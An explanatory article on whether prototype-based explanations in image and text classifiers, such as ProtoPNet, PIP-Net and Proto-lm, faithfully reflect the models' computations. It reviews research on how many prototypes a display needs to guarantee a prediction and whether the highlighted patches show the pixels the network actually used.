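# Are prototype explanations faithful? How they inherit dataset bias and can mislead users about a model's reasoning

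## What is a prototype explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A prototype explanation describes a machine learning model's output in terms of training examples, or parts of them, that the input resembles. In the best-known example, a user gives an image classifier a photograph of a small brown bird. The classifier identifies it as a clay-colored sparrow and returns several pairs of pictures. One pair shows the user's photograph with a box around the bird's head, next to the head of a clay-colored sparrow from the training set. Another pair does the same for the bars on the wing. Each pair has a number showing how strong the match is. The user is meant to conclude that "this looks like that," meaning that the classifier chose the species because parts of this bird resemble parts of sparrows in its training data.

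*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019, introduced the network behind this example, ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"). Chen, Li and colleagues modelled its display on the way people defend hard visual judgements. A radiologist, for instance, compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. A person who argues this way may be rationalising a decision made on other grounds. Similarly, the classifier's display may not reflect how it reached its decision. Whether it does depends on where in the computation the comparison happens and how much of that computation the pictures convey.

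### Where the comparison happens

In the simplest kind of prototype explanation, the comparison happens outside the model. An engineer trains an ordinary classifier, and a separate procedure then searches the training data for examples to show beside the input, such as typical members of the predicted class. These explanations are called post-hoc, or "after the fact". The classifier doesn't use the examples to reach its output, so the output would be the same if the procedure had picked others. Chen and colleagues make this point against rival image models. They write that anyone can find the training patches that most strongly activate a unit of a trained network and call them prototypes, but these prototypes take no part in the computation, so explanations built on them are not always faithful to the decision.

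The alternative is to make the comparison a step in the decision. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) does this with whole images of handwritten digits. An encoder compresses a digit's 784 pixels into 40 numbers, which form a point in a 40-dimensional latent space. The network measures the squared distance from that point to each of 15 prototype vectors in the same space, then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the distances. In the simplest version, with one prototype per class and a fixed weight of −1, the network picks the class of the nearest prototype.

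A prototype vector is only a list of numbers, so Li and colleagues trained a decoder to turn latent vectors back into images and used it to draw the prototypes. To tie the prototypes to real data, the training objective penalises any prototype that lies far from every training example, and any training example that lies far from every prototype. (Li and colleagues note that in some other work "prototype" means an average of several examples, which need not resemble any one of them.) Their network was almost as accurate as an ordinary network of similar complexity, scoring 99.22% on the standard test digits against 99.23%. They claimed that its explanations were "loyal to what the network actually computes".

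Digits are easy, but Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Comparing whole birds is also coarse when two species differ by a stripe on the wing. ProtoPNet therefore drops the decoder and compares parts. Its design became the template for a family of part-prototype networks, image classifiers that score parts of an image by their similarity to stored prototypes and add up the scores. *This looks like what?*, a 2025 survey by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, collected 53 papers on such models from leading venues, 42 of them about images. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes a competing design, still describes ProtoPNet and its variants as the dominant paradigm among image models with built-in interpretability. Most of the evidence on whether prototype explanations are faithful concerns this family.

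### How ProtoPNet reaches a score

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. Its encoder is a standard convolutional network, already trained to recognise everyday objects. The encoder turns each photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.

The system stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as the vector in a cell. For every prototype the network measures the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells, which makes 98,000 distances per photograph. It then converts each distance into a similarity score:

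s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) explains that ε prevents numerical overflow; without it, two identical vectors would cause a division by zero.

If ε = 0.0001, a cell close to a prototype, at d² = 0.05, gives 1.05 / 0.0501, or about 20.96, and the logarithm of that is a score of about 3.04. A cell at d² = 1 gives 2 / 1.0001, and a score of about 0.69. A perfect match would score about 9.21, a maximum set only by ε. At large distances the score approaches zero but never goes below it. The score changes fastest at small distances. Shrinking d² from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it by more than 1.5, whereas increasing d² from 1 to 10 lowers it by only 0.6. So the score mainly separates good matches from very good ones. It is not a percentage or a probability, and a score of 3.04 has no meaning outside the network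 that produced it.

Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per cell, and the network keeps only the highest. A head prototype therefore scores equally well wherever a matching head appears in the photograph.

Each species receives a weighted sum of the 2,000 prototype scores, and a standard function (softmax) turns the sums into probabilities. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. In Chen and colleagues' introductory example, the photograph scores 3.954 on a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. With only those two prototypes and the starting weights, clay-colored sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.72, about 3.23, and Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 1.98, about −0.53. The last stage of training adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards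 zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it is not that one".

For most of training, the prototypes are free vectors that the training algorithm adjusts together with the encoder. Besides penalizing wrong answers, the objective has a term that pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of its own species, and another that pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. The resulting vectors don't correspond to any picture, so Chen and colleagues add a step called projection. For each prototype, the program searches every patch of every training image of that species for the one with the nearest vector, and replaces the prototype with that vector, so that each prototype exactly matches one patch of a real photograph.

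Overwriting the vectors could make the classifier less accurate. A theorem in the ProtoPNet paper shows that confident correct predictions survive if projection moves the prototypes only a little. The guarantee is loose, because with ten prototypes per class it applies only when the scores of the top two species differ by at least about 13.9 before projection. The measured accuracies are more reassuring. ProtoPNet came within 3.5 percentage points of the same six encoders without prototypes, and was slightly more accurate with two of them.

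Later networks keep this structure but change its components. In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) list versions that measure the angle between two vectors instead of the distance, and others that treat a prototype as a probability distribution around a point. The angle may be the better choice in practice, since Moffett, Willard and colleagues find in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that using it makes the original ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings.

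### From the scores to the picture

A prototype is a vector, so the program has to make a picture of it for the user. It runs the training photograph that the vector came from through the network again, which produces a 7 by 7 map of 49 scores for that prototype. The program enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, interpolating between the cells, and marks the pixels whose values reach the 95th percentile. The picture of the prototype is the part of the photograph inside the smallest rectangle that encloses those pixels. The program also makes a map for the same prototype from the user's own photograph and lays it over the image as a heatmap, with a box around the most active region.

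Chen and colleagues give the example of a red-bellied woodpecker. The prototype of a woodpecker's head matches the head in the photograph with a score of 6.499, and a wing prototype matches the wing with 4.392. (If ε were 0.0001, those scores would correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012.) For each species, the network multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products to get a total. The reader sees a list of the scores with a small picture beside each one.

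The network used the scores, weights and totals on the sheet to make its decision. The enlarged map, the percentile and the rectangle are added afterwards, only for the reader. Replacing the 95th percentile with the 80th would enlarge every box without changing any prediction. The percentile rule also sets a minimum size for the picture of a prototype, because the top 5% of a photograph this large is about 2,500 pixels. That is more than twice the area of the 32 by 32 tile that a single cell would cover if the grid were laid over the image.

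### Faithful and plausible

Whether an explanation built this way is good depends on its purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

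Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon do better with this system, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Neither better user performance nor user approval is therefore evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

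In the sparrow example, a reader who finds the two heads alike learns that the explanation is plausible. Testing whether it is faithful requires intervening on the model or its input. One family of tests erases the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass every such test. They call for a graded notion of faithfulness, so that a researcher could call a method faithful enough for a given use, or faithful for some inputs and not for others. The tests can also conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their examples are importance scores and selected passages of the input, not prototypes, but their diagnosis is useful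 here too: only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and a form of explanation may leave open what it claims.

### The case for models interpretable by design

Networks like ProtoPNet are well regarded largely because of an argument by Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who co-authored both ProtoPNet and the digit network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) examines the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. She argues that the explanation cannot always match the original model, because if it did, it would be a transparent replacement and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

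Matching a model's outputs also doesn't make an explanation faithful. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record and never receives a person's race. Because race correlates with both inputs in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, but it would give a false account of how the original works. Rudin argues that heatmaps have a different weakness because they leave out what the network does with the highlighted region. In one of her examples, the heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in the same photograph look essentially the same.

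She proposes building models whose form people can follow instead of explaining opaque ones. For images, she offers the prototype network, whose explanations she says "are the actual computations of the model". People who build these systems still find her argument persuasive. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) presents prototype networks as the answer to the inherent unfaithfulness of post-hoc methods, and Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, describe the networks' self-explanations as faithful.

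Part of this is correct. ProtoPNet's architecture gives its prototypes an advantage over examples retrieved after training to explain an ordinary classifier, because the prototypes contribute to the model's output. Deleting a woodpecker prototype lowers the woodpecker's total score, whereas deleting a retrieved example leaves the ordinary classifier's output unchanged.

But this argument covers only the last layers. Before the model compares anything, an encoder turns the pixels into 49 vectors, and that encoder is the kind of deep network that Rudin calls a black box. "The squared distance between these two vectors is 0.05" faithfully reports the arithmetic but would mean nothing to a birdwatcher, who instead gets two cropped photographs to compare. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking built-in interpretability on trust for a similar reason. They give the example of attention, the mechanism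 by which a language model weights the words of its input. The model does use these weights, and researchers treated them as explanations until later work cast doubt on what they reveal. In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, the claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same tests as any other.

### What a reader of the display has to accept

Elhadri and colleagues explain that the field regards ProtoPNet as interpretable because its last layer is a simple sum, the sum depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. A person looking at the woodpecker's score sheet assumes more than that, and it helps to consider each of these assumptions separately, since any one can be false while the others are true.

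The display implies that the prototypes it shows account for the decision. The network added up 2,000 weighted scores for every species, but a display has room for perhaps ten prototypes. The claim holds if the scores shown would guarantee the same decision whatever the other scores were. ProtoPNet explanations usually show a fixed number of the best matches, and Soria and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how many a given decision needs.

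The boxes imply that the network compared this patch of the photograph with that patch of the training image. In fact, the network compared the vector in one cell with a stored vector, so a box is accurate only if the contents of the cell came from the pixels inside the box. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) uses the term "region-faithful" for the strict version of this requirement, in which nothing outside a region contributes to that region's score. A convolutional encoder does not guarantee this, because a cell can take in pixels from well outside its own tile of the image.

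A reader who is told that one red head looks "like" another assumes that the network matched them for being red heads. That assumption is safe in general only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) writes this condition as an equivalence and tests it in both directions. The training objective gives no reason to expect the condition to hold. It rewards correct species names, patches that lie near prototypes of their own species, and patches that lie far from prototypes of other species, and none of its terms refers to what a person would see.

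## Are the prototypes shown enough to account for the decision?

A display of ProtoPNet's strongest prototypes can show their scores correctly but omit other scores that determined the prediction. An explanation is sufficient if every input that matches the facts in it would get the same prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses a small made-up network to show how the strongest prototypes can be insufficient.

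### Two penguins with the same explanation

The network uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. As in ProtoPNet, each class's score is a weighted sum of the prototypes' highest scores. The table gives the weights, and the scores for two photographs.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, photograph A | Score, photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
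| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the emperor's total is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal's is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. For photograph B, the royal's total is still 115, but the emperor's rises to 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the network predicts an emperor.

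A display of only the strongest prototype would show a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8 for both photographs. "It is a royal penguin because it has a royal's beak" sounds like a good reason for the first prediction, but the network classifies the second photograph as an emperor despite the same beak and score.

Listing more prototypes solves the problem, because in a ranked list no unlisted score can be higher than the lowest listed one. In photograph A, the top score is 8. If only that prototype is listed, the other four could also score as high as 8, and the emperor would win by 216 to 120. Once the list includes the neck patch, which scores 3, the remaining scores can't exceed 3. The emperor can then get at most 81 against the royal's 95, so two prototypes are enough to guarantee "royal penguin". Photograph B needs four, because with only three listed, the crests could still score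 as high as 6, and the royal would win by 170 to 130.

### Guaranteeing the prediction

Researchers in formal explainable AI, who look for explanations with mathematical guarantees, call a sufficient set of facts an abductive explanation. For an image classifier, this is usually a set of pixels such that any image with the same values in those pixels gets the same class. Finding such a set requires computationally demanding calls to an automated prover, and people learn little from a list of pixels. Soria and colleagues therefore applied the idea to the latent space instead of to pixels.

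Their abductive latent explanation is a set of comparisons between cells of the encoder's grid and prototypes, together with a rule for what those comparisons imply about all the others. Write E for the set, f for the encoder, κ for the whole classifier and φ for the condition that the set imposes. For an input v with predicted class c, the explanation is correct if

for every input x, φ_E(f(x), f(v)) implies κ(x) = c.

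The explanation is minimal if removing any comparison would lose the guarantee.

The simplest rule is the ranking used for the penguins, where every unlisted prototype scores between zero and the lowest score on the list. Distances give another. The prototypes stay fixed after training, so a program can measure how far apart they are. For a cell's vector z and two prototypes p and q, the triangle inequality gives

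|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q).

Suppose a cell is 0.2 from a sparrow-head prototype, which is 1.0 from a woodpecker-head prototype. The cell must then be between 0.8 and 1.2 from the woodpecker prototype. ProtoPNet's formula, with ε = 0.0001, converts those two limits to scores of about 0.94 and 0.53, so the reported comparison with the sparrow prototype restricts the unreported woodpecker score to a narrow range.

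Knowing the distances to more prototypes can narrow the range again. One distance places the cell's vector on a sphere around a prototype, and two distances place it where two spheres meet. Soria and colleagues enclose that intersection in a new sphere, which is never larger than the smaller of the original two.

To check a candidate explanation, the program takes each rival class and gives every unlisted prototype the permitted score that most helps that rival. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, the explanation guarantees the prediction. Otherwise, the program adds another comparison and checks again. When it works with distances, it finally goes back through the list and deletes every comparison the guarantee doesn't need.

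### How many comparisons real images need

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average length of a guaranteed explanation, first as a ranked list of prototype scores and then as a set of cell-and-prototype pairs found with the triangle inequality.

| Images | Prototypes | Scores, right predictions | Scores, wrong predictions | Pairs, right predictions | Pairs, wrong predictions |
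|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | none sampled | 6.2 | none sampled |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
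| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

Only for the digits would a display of ten prototypes be long enough on average. A correct bird prediction needed 217 scores, about a ninth of all the prototypes. For wrong predictions on birds, and on cats and dogs, the triangle method found no guarantee until it had listed every pair in the network. (Soria and colleagues write that this also happened with flowers, but their average of 973.5 is far below the 16,320 pairs available.)

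Each score on a ranked bird list stands for 49 comparisons, so Soria and colleagues multiply the length of those lists by 49 to compare them fairly with the triangle-inequality lists. By that count, accounting for a correct bird prediction takes 10,632 comparisons with the ranking rule and 671 with the triangle inequality.

They conclude that nearly all of these networks' original explanations are misleading, but their averages don't establish "nearly all". With a mean of 12.3 for correct predictions on cars, many cars may still have needed fewer than ten. "Misleading" here means that some combination of unseen scores, compatible with the display, would change the prediction. The program tries every combination within the limits, including some that may never occur in a photograph, such as a bird with the strongest features of several species at once. The lengths therefore measure how many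 scores are needed to guarantee a prediction, not how often two real photographs share a display and get different predictions.

### Do other designs need fewer prototypes?

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method in *Beyond $L_2$* to networks that measure similarity in other ways, and the ranking rule works for all of them. For networks that compare angles, they use a version of the triangle inequality that holds on the surface of a sphere. The argument is simpler for PIP-Net, a part-prototype network with no stored prototype vectors. Each number in a PIP-Net cell is one prototype's score, and the scores in a cell add up to 1, so if one prototype scores 0.9, no other can score more than 0.1 there. PIP-Net's weights are also never negative and mostly zero. A list of the prototypes with a non-zero weight for the predicted class therefore gives that class's exact total, and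 only the other classes' totals remain uncertain.

On the bird photographs, the ranked lists averaged 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet and 95 for a version that treats prototypes as probability distributions. The average was 67 for ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes, 58 for TesNet, which compares angles, and 18 for PIP-Net. All five networks were between 81% and 87% accurate, so those with shorter explanations weren't obviously less accurate.

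Explanation length varied widely around these averages. PIP-Net's average of 18 has a standard deviation of 38, so some photographs needed far longer lists, and its shortest explanations for flowers averaged 103 prototypes. Soria and colleagues report that PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on all three datasets they used, but TesNet may have had shorter ones for cats and dogs. It needed only 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16 if it had 370 like ProtoPNet, while PIP-Net needed 30. Results also depend on the training run, since the ProtoPNet in the earlier paper needed an average of 239 scores for birds, not 314.

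Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, counted active prototypes, those scoring more than a tenth of the highest score in the image. On average, a bird photograph activated 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, 168 of ProtoPool's 205, and 68 of the 858 that PIP-Net kept after training. On a set of ten animal classes, PIP-Net's count was nearly the same, at 71, while ProtoPNet had 16 active prototypes and ProtoPool had 3.

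An active prototype may still have no influence on a given class. In Schlinge and colleagues' ProtoPNet for birds, 99.3% of the weights between prototypes and species were effectively zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per species. Those 14 scores could account for a sparrow species' total, but the model's choice of that species also depends on the totals of the 199 others. Ruling out those other species probably accounts for much of a guaranteed explanation's length.

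Schlinge and colleagues also removed the prototypes that seemed to represent background instead of a particular species. Removing these, about 108 of the 2,000, lowered accuracy on birds from 70.2% to 69.1%. They infer that these prototypes still play a significant role in the classification. The evidence is weak, because the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, and accuracy rose slightly on the ten animal classes.

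Their evaluation includes a group of measures called output-completeness, which test the pictures used to show each prototype. For each of an image's five strongest prototypes, the program draws a box around the pixels that a visualisation method marks as most relevant. It then adds noise to everything outside the box and records how much the prototype's score and location change. A large change means the box left out pixels that mattered. These measures don't test whether the five prototypes are sufficient to explain the decision, because a network could do perfectly on all five while a sixth, which wasn't shown, decided the outcome.

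### The price of a guarantee

Soria and colleagues accept that explanations this long are "arguably not human-interpretable", and present this as a finding about the networks, not a limitation of their method. A designer therefore has to choose between showing five prototypes, which a person can read but which may not determine the prediction, and showing the 217 that do determine it, which few people will read.

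The length of an explanation may warn users that a prediction is uncertain, even if they don't read the list. Wrong predictions needed longer explanations on average than right ones in all six collections that had wrong predictions, and Soria and colleagues suggest using length as a sign of uncertainty. One likely reason is that wrong predictions are often close calls, and unseen scores can more easily overturn a small lead. The averages don't show how reliable the warning would be for a single photograph, or whether it would work better than reporting the gap between the top two classes.

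A simpler improvement is to choose the few displayed prototypes more carefully. Suppose the penguin network ranked them by their contribution to the predicted class, which is the score multiplied by the weight. The display for photograph A would still show the royal's beak, which contributes 80 points, but the display for photograph B would show the emperor's neck patch, which contributes 70. Each display would then show evidence for the class that the network predicted, and the royal's beak would no longer appear as the reason for calling a bird an emperor. The evidence in either display would still not be enough to guarantee the prediction.

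### Prototypes in text classifiers

The same question about ranking arose with text. A prototype-based language model puts a layer of prototypes on top of a language model and explains its output with whole training texts instead of image patches. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) built one, *Proto-lm*, on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and BART. It turns an input, such as a film review, into one vector, measures that vector's similarity to each prototype and computes a weighted sum of the similarities for each class. Xie and colleagues argued that its explanations are faithful because anyone can see exactly how much each prototype contributes to the output.

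Xie and colleagues supported this claim with two tests that other researchers had designed for highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the percentage by which the output for the predicted class falls when the program removes the prototypes most similar to the input, by setting their weights to zero. Sufficiency here is the percentage by which that output falls when the program keeps only those prototypes. It measures a loss of confidence and doesn't guarantee that the prototypes are sufficient. Xie and colleagues removed or kept between 1% and 50% of the prototypes and averaged the results over four language tasks. Generally, removing more of the most similar prototypes reduced the output more, and keeping more of them preserved it better. Removing the least similar ones made relatively little difference.

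Two years later, the same three researchers and Andrew Koulogeorge rejected this evidence in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (2025). They found two points where the explanations of such models differ from the models' computations.

Proto-lm and an earlier model, ProtoTEx, choose which prototypes to show by how close they are to the input, ignoring the weights in the final layer. A distant prototype with a large weight can contribute more than a close one with a small weight, and the reader won't see it. Negative weights also complicate the ranking, because a class can win on evidence against its rivals. Koulogeorge and colleagues didn't test image models, saying that they knew of no unfaithful prototype networks in vision. But ranking by similarity alone also makes the two penguins look the same.

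Proto-lm and ProtoTEx omit ProtoPNet's projection step, so their prototypes are vectors that need not match any training text. To show a prototype to a reader, the program displays the training text with the nearest vector, although that text's vector plays no part in the prediction. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its displayed text, for both models on two datasets, and found it was above zero every time. This confirms that the displayed texts are only stand-ins for the prototypes, but it is harder to judge how poor they are, since a small gap might make no difference to a reader.

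The earlier tests couldn't have detected this gap, because they removed or kept the prototypes themselves and never used the displayed texts. They do help assess the choice of prototypes. If removing the most similar ones reduces the output most, then similarity is a reasonable guide to influence on average, even if it fails for particular inputs.

Koulogeorge and colleagues address both points with a method called Faithful Alignment. It ranks prototypes by weight times similarity for the predicted class and eliminates negative weights. After training, it also replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training text, as ProtoPNet does with patches.

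On average, the repair raised proto-lm's accuracy by 0.72 percentage points and that of a third model, ProtoPatient, by 0.64, but lowered ProtoTEx's by 2.94. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the losses as minor, but some were large. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, ProtoTEx fell from 66.7% to 53.0% with BERT and from 77.6% to 63.1% with BART. The task has two possible answers, so 53% is little better than guessing. Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because ProtoTEx doesn't assign its prototypes to fixed classes, so the nearest training text may belong to the wrong class.

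They didn't measure faithfulness before and after the repair, arguing that no existing measure applies to explanations made of whole examples. They relied instead on the architecture, and their argument is sound as far as it goes, because the vectors of the displayed texts do enter the sum after the repair. But a repaired model still shows only a few of its prototypes. The largest contributions to the winning class don't show how much the hidden prototypes add to other classes, so even this display may not be enough to determine the prediction.

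## Does the highlighted patch show what the network compared?

A display can list enough prototypes and still highlight the wrong pixels. A box in ProtoPNet's display is accurate only if the network computed the matching cell from the pixels inside the box.

### One cell and the pixels behind it

On a 7 by 7 grid over a photograph 224 pixels wide, the program treats each cell as a 32-pixel square, about 2% of the picture. The cell's receptive field, meaning all the pixels that can affect its vector, is much larger. In a convolutional encoder, each number in a layer typically depends on a 3 by 3 block of the layer below, so it depends on 5 by 5 pixels after two layers and 7 by 7 after three. The encoder also halves its grid several times, and each halving doubles the distance that later layers reach. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives a receptive field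 of 427 by 427 pixels for ResNet-50, a common encoder. That is nearly twice the width of the photograph.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, examined the encoders used in earlier part-prototype networks. In most of them, the average receptive field was the entire image. The smallest, in VGG19, covered about 70% of it. They conclude that these networks localise to the whole image, regardless of which region the boxes mark.

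The highlighted box can misrepresent what the network compared in two ways. It can be too small, because it encloses the top 5% of the enlarged similarity map although pixels elsewhere also contributed. It can also be in the wrong place, because its position is correct only if the top-left cell of the grid describes the top-left corner of the photograph, and nothing in the architecture ensures this.

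*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves the second point with a tiny network. Its input is a 3 by 3 image in which only the top-left pixel is lit. Each of its two layers copies to each position the value one step up and to the left, and the second layer keeps only every other position. The signal ends up in the bottom-right cell of a 2 by 2 grid. Enlarging that grid would highlight the bottom-right corner of the image, where every pixel is blank.

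The example shows that enlarging the map can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks. Similarly, the size of a cell's receptive field is the number of pixels that can affect the cell, however weakly. Measuring how much they do affect it requires experiments.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested the boxes on each bird photograph in the test set. Their program found the highest-scoring prototype and drew its box, using the 90th percentile of the map. It then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower that prototype's score as far as possible. If the score had depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would not have changed.

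ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% on average. The box also moved, with the old and new boxes sharing about 76% of their combined area, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. The score of TesNet, which compares angles, fell by only 3.4%. ProtoTree, which sends a photograph down a decision tree by checking for a prototype at each branch, saw its score fall by 6.5% and its accuracy by 12.1 points. Receptive fields seem to matter, as Sacha and colleagues expected. When they gave ProtoPNet a VGG16 encoder, which has a narrower field than their usual ResNet-34, its score fell by 7.0%.

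This is a worst-case test, because the program searched for the most damaging changes. Those changes may work through influences that hardly matter in ordinary photographs. The lost accuracy is weaker evidence than the lower scores, because the area outside the box often contains much of the bird, and other prototypes depend on that area.

Sacha and colleagues also tried to remove the problem by changing how the network is trained. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with everything blanked out except the region highlighted for one prototype of the correct species. The training penalizes differences between the two similarity maps. They combined this with covering random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. With both changes, the fall in ProtoPNet's score shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about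 76.5%. The extra pass made training about 40% longer.

Other networks responded differently to the training. ProtoPool's score still fell by 8.4%, compared with 11.2% before. ProtoTree kept its accuracy with a light penalty but lost ten points with the heaviest one. In every case, the training reduces the influence of outside pixels but doesn't rule it out. The program still draws its boxes the same way. Sacha and colleagues measured the improvement on test photographs, so their results don't show how much more accurate the prototypes' own pictures became.

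### Tracing the score back to the pixels

Another kind of repair keeps the trained network unchanged and computes the highlighted region differently. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) proposed prototypical relevance propagation in *This looks more like that*. The method starts from a prototype's similarity score and distributes it backwards through the encoder.

The program first assigns the whole score to the winning cell, then divides it among the 128 numbers in that cell's vector, giving more to the numbers closest to the prototype's. If there were only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, their shares would be proportional to 1/0.01 and 1/0.04, or 80% and 20%. The program then passes the shares down layer by layer, in proportion to how much each number in the layer below contributed, until they reach the pixels. The same procedure works on the training image behind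 the prototype, so it corrects both pictures without changing the network's predictions.

To compare the two kinds of map, Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to half the stop signs in a set of traffic photographs and trained a ProtoPNet on the set. On a test photograph with the square, the enlarged maps of the ten stop-sign prototypes covered wide areas around it. The redrawn maps marked the square itself, clearly for seven prototypes and more weakly for the other three. One redrawn map also marked the letters "ST".

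Pictures like these don't establish that the marked pixels matter, though they are persuasive. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) ranked the pixels by each kind of map, blacked out up to 2% of the image, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, and measured what fraction of the prototype's score remained. A lower fraction means that the map ranked more influential pixels first. They compared the enlarged map, relevance propagation, SmoothGrads (which estimates how sensitive the score is to each pixel by averaging over noisy copies of the image) and a random map as a baseline. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the prototype's training image and the second is for a test photograph, all with a ResNet-50 encoder.

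| Network and images | Enlarged map | Relevance propagation | SmoothGrads | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

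The enlarged map did worse than both alternatives in every row, and for ProtoTree it was barely better than chance. For ProtoPNet on birds the differences were small, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped those photographs to the bird, which leaves little background for any map to highlight.

Badly placed patches can make a network look biased when it isn't. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With enlarged maps, 51.9% of ProtoTree's patches in test photographs and 35.4% of its prototypes' own pictures were background. With relevance propagation, both figures fell to 0.5%. A user who saw the enlarged maps would have suspected that ProtoTree identified birds by the branches behind them. In the traffic experiment, the enlarged maps made the network look less biased than it was, because they obscured how heavily the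 prototypes depended on the yellow square.

### How much of the image matters?

Xu-Darme and colleagues also used deletion to estimate how large an area accounts for most of a score. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, blacking out less than 2% of a prototype's training image removed 80% of the prototype's score. The figure was about 7% for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG19. This is consistent with Carmichael and colleagues' findings, because a cell can depend slightly on every pixel and heavily on a few.

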